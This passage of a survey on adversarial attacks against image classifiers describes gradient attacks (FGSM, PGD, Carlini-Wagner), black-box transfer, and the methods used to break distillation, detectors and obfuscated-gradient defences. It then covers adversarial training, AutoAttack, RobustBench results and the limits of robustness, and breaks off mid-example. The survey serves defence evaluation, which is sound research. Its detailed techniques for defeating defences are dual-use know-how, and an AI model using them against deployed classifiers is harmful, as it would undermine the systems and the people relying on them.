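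Much of the work in this period used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Attacks were held to an L-infinity limit of about 0.031, which meant they could change each colour value in a pixel by at most 8 levels out of 256. ImageNet, which has larger photographs of a thousand kinds of object, was the harder test.

### Three gradient attacks

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

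$$x' = x + \epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here *θ* stands for the model's weights, *y* for the right answer and *L* for the loss. The attacker computes how the loss changes with each pixel, keeps only the sign, and moves every pixel by *ε* in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear model, this is the worst possible change within the limit. With *ε* at 0.25 on MNIST, the method raised one neural network's error rate to 89.4%.

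On a curved function, one big step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^t+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

1. Start from a random point within *ε* of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point *x<sup>t</sup>*.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount *α* in the direction that raises the loss.
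4. If any pixel is now more than *ε* from its original value, set it back to the limit. This is the projection, written Π. Also keep every pixel between black and white.
5. Repeat from step 2, and perhaps run the whole attack again from other random starts.

PGD looks for the most damaging change within a fixed limit. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer *t*. It works on the logits, written *Z*, which are the raw scores that a network computes for each class before turning them into probabilities. In its L2 version the attack minimises

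$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot f(x+\delta),\qquad f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\;-\kappa\Big)$$

Suppose the logits are 9 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", and the attacker wants "dog". Then *f* is 5, and it falls as "dog" catches up. With *κ* at 0, *f* stops falling once the two logits are equal. With *κ* at 10, it keeps falling until "dog" leads by 10, which makes the model very confident in the wrong answer. The constant *c* sets how much weight *f* gets relative to the size of the change. If *c* is too small, the label never flips, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary, so the attacker tries a series of values. To keep pixels valid, the attack writes each new pixel value as ½(tanh *w* + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searches over *w*.

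Attacks did badly when their loss was built on probabilities instead of logits. Carlini and Wagner found that such a loss had a gradient of about one millionth near the original image and about a half near the adversarial one, so no single value of *c* suited both places. Their own attack, which used logits, found an adversarial example for every image tested, with L0 and L2 changes 2 to 10 times smaller than the best earlier attacks needed.

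### Attacking a model without seeing inside it

All three attacks need the model's gradients, but an attacker can often use another model's gradients instead. Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one network are often misclassified by others, a property now called transfer. Examples made for a network with two layers of 200 units caused a 20% error rate in a network with two layers of 100 units, while somewhat stronger random noise caused no errors.

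Substitute models, described earlier, are useful to an attacker who can only send queries because attacks transfer between models. Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes on the target's answers for only 100 PDF files and evaded the target nearly as often as with full knowledge. However, attacking through a substitute requires larger changes to the input. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) reports that 98% of attacks on MNIST transferred between two models trained on separate halves of the data, but with an average L2 change of 5.1, compared with 2.05 when the attacker had full access to the model.

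If the target returns scores as well as labels, an attacker can also estimate its gradient by changing each pixel slightly in turn and measuring how much the score changes. For a 784-pixel image, a simple version of this takes 785 queries per step. Both methods can defeat a defence that only hides the gradient, because the adversarial examples still exist and an attacker can find them by estimating the gradient another way.

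### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation was the first defence to look convincing. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* that the defence cut an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10.

The method changes the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, by adding a "temperature" *T*:

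$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The developer trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. A second network of the same size then learns to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, but runs at temperature 1 in use. Papernot and colleagues hoped this would give a smoother function, and they measured gradients up to 10<sup>30</sup> times smaller.

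In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke it the same month in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They modified a standard attack by scaling the logits back down and making two other small changes. The modified attack produced the wrong answer they had chosen on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. A month later, their new attack succeeded on every image under all three norms. Distillation raised the average L2 change needed from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10.

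They also worked out why the earlier attacks had failed. A network trained at temperature 100 learns to produce logits about 100 times larger, to make up for the division by *T*. If the top two logits in an ordinary network differ by 5, the runner-up gets a probability of a little under 1%. In the distilled network they differ by about 500, and at temperature 1 the runner-up's probability is so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. The gradient rounds to zero as well, so the earlier attacks couldn't use it to find adversarial examples, even though they still existed.

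Scaling the logits back down didn't make the fast gradient sign method work against distillation, and Carlini and Wagner said they couldn't explain why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later showed that a simple version of that method does get past distillation if it aims for a particular wrong answer instead of any wrong answer, so breaking the defence hadn't required a sophisticated attack.

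### Ten detectors

Some researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner tested ten such detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. One didn't know the detector existed, one knew everything about it, and one knew how it worked but not its trained weights.

Six of the ten defences did much worse than their inventors had believed, even against the first attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the inventors had. None of the ten withstood the second attacker. The L2 changes on MNIST in the table can be compared with 2.05 for an undefended network.

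| What the detector relied on | Result |
|---|---|
| An extra output class for adversarial images | The informed attack always worked, with an average change of 2.26. |
| A second network that examines the image | The informed attack always worked, with an average change of 2.31. |
| A second network that examines the classifier's inner layers | The informed attack beat it on CIFAR-10 with changes 34% larger, still invisible. |
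| Unusual values in the image's minor statistical components | It worked only on MNIST, and an informed attacker could leave those components alone. |
| A classifier that sees only the image's main components | It was easier to fool than an ordinary undefended network of a better design. |
| Statistical components of the inner layers | It rejected more than 90% of normal images when tested on the stronger attack. |
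| A test of whether a whole batch of images looks natural | It missed a batch of 100 adversarial images on MNIST, and one of 10,000 on CIFAR-10. |
| Closeness to training images in the last inner layer | It failed on CIFAR-10. On MNIST the change rose to 3.81, which people begin to notice. |
| Disagreement between randomised copies of the network | The informed attack worked 98% of the time. The change rose to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold on CIFAR-10, where it was still invisible. |
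| Blurring the image first | The informed attack needed no larger change than before. |

The detector based on minor components looked effective because of the dataset it was tested on. Adversarial MNIST digits differed from normal ones in those components, but only because the edges of MNIST images are almost always blank and the attacks had put faint marks there. On CIFAR-10, where photographs fill the frame, the difference disappeared.

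The detector that used randomised copies did best. In their first informed attack, Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and detector into one function, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. If they had stopped there, the defence would have appeared partly successful. But they found that their function was badly suited to gradient descent and replaced it with one that averaged the loss over many randomised copies, which raised the attack's success rate to 98%.

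Researchers kept proposing new detectors, and *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) showed how to evade more of them.

### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018 most people proposing defences knew they had to test them with strong, repeated gradient attacks. Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations that claimed to resist attackers with full access to the model and offered no mathematical proof. Seven had designs that obscured the gradients. The group called these obfuscated gradients, distinguished three kinds and had a technique for overcoming each.

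**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step with no useful slope. Rounding is a simple case. If a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before classifying, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect at all, so the gradient is zero. But the rounded image *g(x)* looks much like *x*. An attacker can therefore run the real defence forwards, and when computing the gradient pretend that the rounding step did nothing:

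$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(x)}$$

The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. If the troublesome operation changes its input more drastically, the attacker replaces it with a smooth function that resembles it. Athalye and colleagues named this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The attacker should normally use the approximation only to calculate the gradient, because using it in the forward run as well made the attack far weaker or useless.

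**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that add randomness, for example by resizing each image by a random amount. A gradient computed for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws *t*, using the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

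This technique is called Expectation over Transformation. Ten draws per step were enough to defeat a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network. The paper that proposed the random-resizing defence had dismissed an attack over a large number of random patterns as "computationally impossible".

**Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence runs a long calculation before classifying, such as hundreds of steps that "purify" the image. The gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control as it passes back through every step. The attacker can avoid this by searching over different variables. If the defence replaces each image with the nearest one that an image generator can produce, the attacker can search over the generator's inputs for an image that the classifier gets wrong. An ideal purifier would leave that image unchanged because the generator can already produce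 it, so the attacker doesn't need a gradient through the purifying steps.

The table compares the accuracy under attack that each defence's inventors claimed with the accuracy that Athalye and colleagues found. The datasets and limits differ, so the rows aren't comparable with one another.

| Defence | Gradient problem | Claimed | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
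| Input transformations, such as compressing the image or rebuilding it from clean patches | Shattered, some also stochastic | Over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure for spotting adversarial images | Shattered | Inventors' own adaptive attack never worked | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network | Stochastic | Tested only with one-step attacks | 0% |
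| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image to a more probable one nearby | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN, which replaces the image with a generated one | Vanishing | Over 95% at best | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | 16% | 15% |
| Adversarial training | None | 46% | 47% |

Athalye and colleagues count six of the seven defences as completely circumvented and Defense-GAN as partly so. Their attack worked every time against an ideal purifier, but Defense-GAN's actual purifier was imprecise and altered the adversarial images in ways that disrupted the attack. They used the approximation technique instead and succeeded 45% of the time. Local intrinsic dimensionality was meant as a way of studying adversarial examples and had not been proposed as a defence. Athalye and colleagues beat it with ordinary attacks that aimed for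 very confident wrong answers, and in one test the detector passed 97% of the results as normal.

Several of the original papers contained evidence of the problem. The thermometer encoding paper reported that the encoding, combined with adversarial training, kept 80% accuracy against an attacker with full access, but only 67% against examples transferred from another model. An attacker with more information should never do worse, so the full-access attack must have been faulty. The new attack reduced accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Other warning signs are a one-step attack that beats a repeated one, random guessing that finds adversarial examples where gradient descent found none, and a success rate that doesn't rise as the limit on changes grows. These problems aren't specific to images, and people testing defences for language models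 made much the same mistakes a few years later.

### Why adversarial training survived

Adversarial training means training the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried a version in 2014. Mądry and colleagues turned it into a clear objective:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

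The expression to the right of "min" is the worst-case loss defined earlier, with the L-infinity norm as the distance. Training adjusts the weights *θ* to lower it. In practice, each round of training runs PGD on a batch of images against the current model, uses the altered images to update the weights, and then discards them. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst-case input gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, but the loss still fell steadily.

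Generating a set of adversarial examples once and training on those would take much less computation, but each example is only one of a vast number of permitted changes, and it was the worst one for the weights at the time. In the linear model with 1,000 features, training on a fixed shift would change the weights until that shift did little harm. The attacker would then compute a new shift from the new weights. Running PGD inside the training loop updates the attack whenever the model changes, so learning a few particular examples doesn't help much.

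Results from two defences support this. The detector with an extra output class, trained on precomputed examples, caught 98.5% of new examples made in the same way, but an attack on the finished model succeeded every time. Cascade adversarial training, which combined examples precomputed on an earlier model with one-step attacks, kept 16% accuracy against changes of 0.015, compared with over 70% for the method of Mądry and colleagues.

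The attack used in training also has to be strong. Goodfellow and colleagues had generated new adversarial examples throughout training with the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, which cut their network's error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that when the permitted changes are large, a network trained this way learns to recognise only the narrow range of examples that the method produces and has no resistance to PGD.

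Athalye and colleagues found no sign of obfuscated gradients in the defence proposed by Mądry and colleagues. Their attacks worked normally and fooled the model about half the time, no more often than Mądry and colleagues had claimed. Training had reduced the harm that the permitted changes could do, so the defence didn't depend on misdirecting the attacker.

In 2017 the method gave 89.3% accuracy on MNIST against the strongest attack tried, with changes of up to 0.3, and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 brightness levels. Attacks and training methods have both improved since then, so these numbers are now only of historical interest.

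### What adversarial training leaves open

Mądry and colleagues wrote of "guaranteed" robustness, which would be accurate if anyone could compute the inner maximum in their objective exactly, but PGD only approximates it. To test the approximation, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find inputs with much higher loss. This is decent evidence but not a certificate of robustness, and they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

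The protection also applies mainly to the kind and size of change used in training. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply soon after the permitted change passed 0.3. Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST model also resisted L2 attacks fairly well, but Athalye and colleagues cite later work showing that training on L-infinity examples gives only limited robustness under other norms. A developer has to guess what the attacker will do, and an attacker who rotates the image or puts a sticker on the object isn't bound by either norm.

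Adversarial training has drawbacks even if nobody attacks the network. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images was 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Each training step also needed seven extra gradient calculations to run the attack. The method needed larger models too, because small networks sometimes failed to learn and gave the same answer to every image. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues still described it as difficult to apply at the scale of ImageNet.

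## 2019 to 2026: Standard attack suites and robustness rankings

Most of the defences that failed between 2013 and 2018 had passed their inventors' own tests, often because the attacks in those tests were weak or faulty. Researchers responded with written rules for testing a defence, then a fixed set of strong attacks anyone could run, and from 2020 a public ranking of defended models. The ranking shows real progress against small changes to images, nearly all of it from better adversarial training. But some new defences have scored well against the fixed attacks but worse against an attack designed for them.

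### Checking that the attack works

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, by Carlini and colleagues, lists checks that don't depend on how a defence works. Many look for warning signs seen in the 2018 failures. An attacker should never do worse with more steps, a larger limit on changes or fuller access to the model, and should always succeed with no limit on changes. Accuracy should fall as steps increase and then level off, so a tester who stops while it is still falling has stopped too early.

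A failed check shows that something is wrong with the attack, but an attack can pass every check and still be far weaker than one designed for the defence.

### Thirteen defences retested

By 2020 many researchers were testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues selected thirteen such defences from leading conferences and broke them all. They chose the thirteen as teaching examples, so the result doesn't mean that every defence of the period would have failed.

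One of them, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which signals survive, so the network's scores change abruptly and the gradient at any one point doesn't reliably show how they change nearby. Tramèr and colleagues found a usable direction for their attack by averaging over many small random changes. Their attack cut one version of the defence to 0.16% accuracy, according to the public ranking RobustBench.

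The inventors' own adaptive attacks had mostly failed because of ordinary mistakes. Some did not target the most important part of the defence, and others used a loss that could rise without bringing the image closer to being misclassified. No single method worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. AI systems have since begun to write some, but a tailored attack still usually takes skilled work.

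### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, was an attempt to get most of the benefit without tailoring. It runs four attacks one after another:

1. The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It raises the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for training classifiers.
2. The second makes the same kind of search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR).
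3. The third, called FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer.
4. The fourth, the Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps the changes that help.

The DLR loss deals with the problem that made defensive distillation look strong. For logits *z* and right answer *y*, it is

$$\text{DLR}(z,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

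where the bottom line is the gap between the largest logit and the third largest. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 9 and the next two have 4 and −1. The loss is −5/10, or −0.5. Distillation made logits about 100 times larger, which would turn these into 900, 400 and −100, and the loss would still be −0.5. A defence therefore can't hide from this attack just by inflating its logits.

AutoAttack counts an input as safe only if all four attacks fail on it. If two attacks each leave 70% accuracy but fool the model on different inputs, together they leave only 40%, although their average is 70%. Carlini criticised DEEPSEC, an earlier testing platform, for reporting such averages. AutoAttack saves computation by running each attack only on the inputs where the previous ones failed, which doesn't change the final accuracy.

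It also has no settings to tune, so an inventor can't choose a weak configuration by accident. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models and, in all but one case, found lower robust accuracy than the inventors had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

A recent defence shows how much the choice of attack still matters. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, add a small module called A3 that turns down some of a network's internal signals. They compared it with earlier modules on CIFAR-10, using the same adversarially trained network each time:

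| Module | Accuracy under 100-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.51% | 44.28% |
| CAS (2021) | 48.93% | 43.40% |
| CIFS (2021) | 49.45% | 43.65% |
| A3 (2026) | 57.01% | 47.28% |

A3 adds 9.5 points under PGD but 3 under AutoAttack. The two older modules seem to help under PGD and slightly harm the network under AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues also checked A3 for obfuscated gradients by varying the number of steps, the size of the changes and the attacker's access, and it passed all three checks. They deserve credit for reporting both sets of results, since with PGD alone they could have claimed more than three times the improvement.

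### RobustBench and the case for a ranking

Even sound tests are hard to compare when papers use different models, limits and attacks. Vassilev and colleagues, in NIST's reference work, say this routinely makes results in the field incomparable, and they want more standard benchmarks. Papers that use the same attacks can still differ in other details. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tests models on a quarter of the usual images to reduce computation, which makes its accuracy figures about 0.5% higher than those in the public ranking. It tests rival models the same way, so comparisons within the paper are fair, but its figures can't be compared directly with another paper's.

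By 2020 there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was unclear which defences worked. Rankings based only on tailored attacks had not solved the problem. An earlier site, RobustML, depended on volunteers to attack the defences it listed, and too few did. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set out to fix this by running AutoAttack on every submitted model, with the same images and the same limits.

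To make a standard test reliable, Croce and colleagues restricted what could enter:

- The model's gradients must not generally be zero. Otherwise gradient attacks get no guidance, and the alternatives are weaker or need tailoring to each defence.
- The model must give the same answer every time it sees the same input. Randomness makes gradients noisy, and it also makes robust accuracy harder to define.
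- The model must not solve an optimisation problem while classifying, because calculating gradients through that process is very difficult or expensive.

These rules would exclude several of the defences that failed in 2018, such as thermometer encoding, random resizing and Defense-GAN. Croce and colleagues accept that this may bias the ranking, but they would rather leave out some defences than publish unreliable figures. Entrants must also publish a paper and share the trained model, although RobustBench can temporarily list an entry without the model, marked as unverified.

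They still ask other researchers for adaptive attacks because inventors may design defences around AutoAttack, and because AutoAttack sometimes overestimates robustness even for models that meet the rules. On another k-Winners-Take-All model, whose inventors had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, AutoAttack found 18.50%. The Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, had lowered accuracy by more than 10 points after AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks had finished, a sign that the model's gradients were misleading. Running the Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced accuracy to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever the Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2%, and the ranking has a separate column for the lowest accuracy found so far.

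The main RobustBench ranking uses CIFAR-10 with the usual limit of 8 levels. It lists the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues at 44.04% accuracy under attack, close to the 45.8% they had measured, so the method's measured accuracy has hardly changed after years of stronger attacks. By contrast, two defences published at leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 score below 0.3%.

The best score rose to about 66% by the end of 2020, 71% in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Much of this gain came from larger networks and more training data. Most of the leading models train on tens of millions of images produced by image generators, and the top one uses 300 million. A ranking is useful because it makes such patterns easy to see. But it can't show whether a company's product is secure, and Croce and colleagues say that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use.

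### Who leads, and why the answer depends on the attack

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026), a study of 186 models from the RobustBench ranking, lists a model that uses an add-on called MeanSparse as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. The 75.28% figure is from AutoAttack alone, and an adaptive attack reduced it to 73.10%. RobustBench therefore ranks the model second, behind a 2024 model at 73.71%.

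The first-placed model includes MeanSparse, an add-on that replaces internal values close to their average with that average, so that small variations have no effect. This also removes the gradient for those values. The attack that lowered the score used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, a technique Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018 for attacking defences with missing gradients.

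The same thing has happened to other add-ons, as figures from RobustBench show:

| Add-on and dataset | Original model alone | With add-on, AutoAttack | With add-on, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the leading CIFAR-10 model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on a 2023 CIFAR-10 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on a 2023 CIFAR-100 model | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
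| Stable Neural ODE, a block based on differential equations, on a 2021 CIFAR-10 model | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In every row, the add-on appears to help under AutoAttack, but the improvement disappears under a better attack. The attack on Stable Neural ODE was particularly simple, since it included adversarial examples made for the original model. These results leave no good evidence that the add-ons help. They don't quite prove that the add-ons do harm, because the original models might also score lower against attacks designed for them. The automatic warning didn't flag any of the three MeanSparse models, so the absence of a warning isn't much reassurance.

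The real leader may be a model that RobustBench doesn't list. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. They used a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how the patches relate, and trained it adversarially for much longer than usual. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked the 2024 model first in June 2026. The vision transformer's result looks more trustworthy than 75.28% did, because the defence is ordinary adversarial training without an add-on that might obscure gradients. Even so, 74.97% is an upper limit on the model's robust accuracy, like any result from attacks.

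The results of standard adversarial training are also open to doubt. Both leading models use TRADES, a variant that trains on a mixture of normal and adversarial images. Talluri cites 2025 work showing that TRADES can obscure gradients under certain training settings. Talluri also cites an attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences by preventing one part of the loss from dominating the rest. The top few places in the ranking are often separated by less than two points, so a better attack could easily reorder them.

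### Diffusion-based purification

The most serious recent case of overstated robustness involves diffusion-based purification, a defence that RobustBench's rules exclude. It adds random noise to an image, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures. This is meant to remove the attacker's changes along with the noise. An ordinary classifier then labels the cleaned image.

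This is a newer version of the purifying defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018, and it is hard to test for much the same reason, as the gradient has to pass back through many steps. Talluri summarises two studies of the problem. In the first, published in 2025, Kassis and colleagues found that earlier tests had used flawed gradients and had purified each image only once. A single run is a poor test of a random defence because the same image can be classified correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. When they calculated the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness properly, the defence's robustness collapsed, even when each image was purified several times and classified by majority vote. The second study, which introduced a testing method called DiffHammer, independently reached the same conclusion.

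The defence uses random noise, so it can't enter the ranking, and developers considering it have no standard score to consult. The exclusion was sensible in hindsight, because AutoAttack's usual gradient attacks might well have overstated the robustness of such a defence.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

A defended model usually makes more mistakes on normal images than an ordinary model trained without adversarial examples, but papers on defences rarely report how many more. Bunzel calculated the difference for all 186 models by subtracting an ordinary model's accuracy on normal images from the defended model's. The result depends heavily on the choice of ordinary model.

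The best ordinary model is the right comparison for a company deciding what to install, since the company could use that model instead. But that model may also have a better design. To isolate the accuracy lost to adversarial training, Bunzel also compared each defended model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. The table gives averages for each part of the ranking, with losses in percentage points. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 kinds of object.

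| Dataset and limit | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Cost against best ordinary model | Cost against median ordinary model | Cost against similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8 levels | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.71 | 7.11 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8 levels | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 |
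| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4 levels | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 |

These averages include many old models. The ten most robust models on the main CIFAR-10 ranking average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best ordinary model. On CIFAR-100, the top ten still lose 21 points. A small loss in accuracy can also look worse as an error rate. Without any attack, the MeanSparse model gets 6.4% of CIFAR-10 images wrong, about thirteen times the best ordinary model's 0.5%.

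The last column of the table is less reliable than the others, because for 94 of the models Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary model of exactly the same design and used a related one. Some of these substitutes are doubtful. For instance, one popular large network is compared with a smaller relative that scores 95.34%, although another small relative reaches 96%. When only exact matches are counted, the average loss of accuracy is between 4 and 14 points, depending on the dataset. Adversarial training may reduce accuracy by more than this, because many of the leading defended models were trained on millions of generated images that were not used to train the ordinary models.

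Defending a model has reduced its clean accuracy less over time. Defended CIFAR-10 models published in 2019 averaged 87% clean accuracy, and those published in 2023 averaged 93%. But the newest model in Bunzel's data dates from 2024, so the study provides little evidence about the last two years. Wu and colleagues' model, at 95.76%, would be the most accurate on the main CIFAR-10 ranking as well as one of the most robust.

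### Can anyone reach 100%?

The 73.71% model comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who wanted to know why such a simple problem was still unsolved after ten years. They trained hundreds of models of different sizes on different amounts of data, and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from the resources used to train it. If the generated training images were perfectly realistic, their formula would be

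$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. Increasing *N* and *D* shrinks the first two terms towards zero but does not change *E*. Bartoldson and colleagues converted this remaining loss into accuracy and got a ceiling of about 90%.

The formula suggested that the previous record holder was too large for the computing power used to train it. A model less than a third of its size, trained on more data with the same computing power, scored about one point higher. The formula's long-range predictions are less certain. It predicts that reaching human performance would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. That is hundreds of millions of times more than the study's best model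 used, and a better training method could change the formula's constants long before anyone reached that scale.

The team's best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, including those it got wrong without any attack. Three team members and GPT-4, a language model that can interpret images, then tried to label the altered versions of those 2,629 images. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that standard, 727 images were invalid. Some no longer showed anything clear. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model, because the attack had turned a picture of one thing into a fairly convincing picture of another.

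If people labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average score would be 90.46%, which is close to the ceiling from the scaling law. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371 of the remaining 9,273).

Croce and colleagues chose limits from earlier research that were supposed to keep the right label the same. If the human study is right, this assumption fails for at least 7% of the test images, and a model that sees pictures as people do can't score 100%. The exact ceiling is uncertain, partly because the study had only four judges, three of whom had a stake in it. The set of invalid images would also change with the model, because AutoAttack produces new images for each model it attacks. Nobody checked whether an attacker could have invalidated some of the 7,371 images that the model got right, so the ceiling for a human-like model could be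 below 90%.

Wu and colleagues later gained several points with a larger network and longer training, which fits the prediction of slow growth with scale. But 74.97% is too far below 90% to show whether progress stops there.

### Robust models and human categories

Attacks on robust models can also fool people, which suggests that these models might classify images roughly as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with four highly robust ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, for example where one labelled the picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, ten per picture.

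Each classifier agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier, which is about chance. The majority answer among the other participants matched a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures weren't simply ambiguous.

The chance-level figure is partly a result of the design. The two classifiers always gave opposite answers, so only one could agree with a person each time, and the four scores had to average 50%. Reznik and colleagues showed in a simulation that a classifier that categorised as people do could still have scored about 86%, while its rivals fell below 50%, but none of the four came close to 86%.

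Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the pictures. On average they agreed with a given person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The models with higher robust accuracy didn't agree more closely with people.

RobustBench's measure of robustness doesn't cover this. Adversarial training teaches a model to keep its answer the same within a small distance of natural images, and the generated pictures weren't restricted to that region. An attacker who isn't bound by the limit can also search outside it, where a high ranking is a poor guide to how the model will behave.

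## 2018 to 2026: What can be proved about robustness, and what cannot

Attacks give only an upper limit on a model's robust accuracy. A lower limit requires certificates, which prove that no permitted change to an input can alter the model's answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) divides certification methods into exact and conservative ones. An exact method determines whether a harmful change exists. A conservative method either proves that none exists or gives no result, which may happen even when the input is safe. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model gets right and for which the proof succeeds.

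### Passing a whole region through a network

There are far too many permitted versions of an image to test one by one, so a verifier works out what range of values each part of the network could take. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, *a* and *b*, both equal to 0.5, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.1. The network computes

$$u=\max(0,\,a-b),\qquad v=\max(0,\,b-a),\qquad \text{score}=0.3-u-v$$

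and gives the right answer if the score is above zero.

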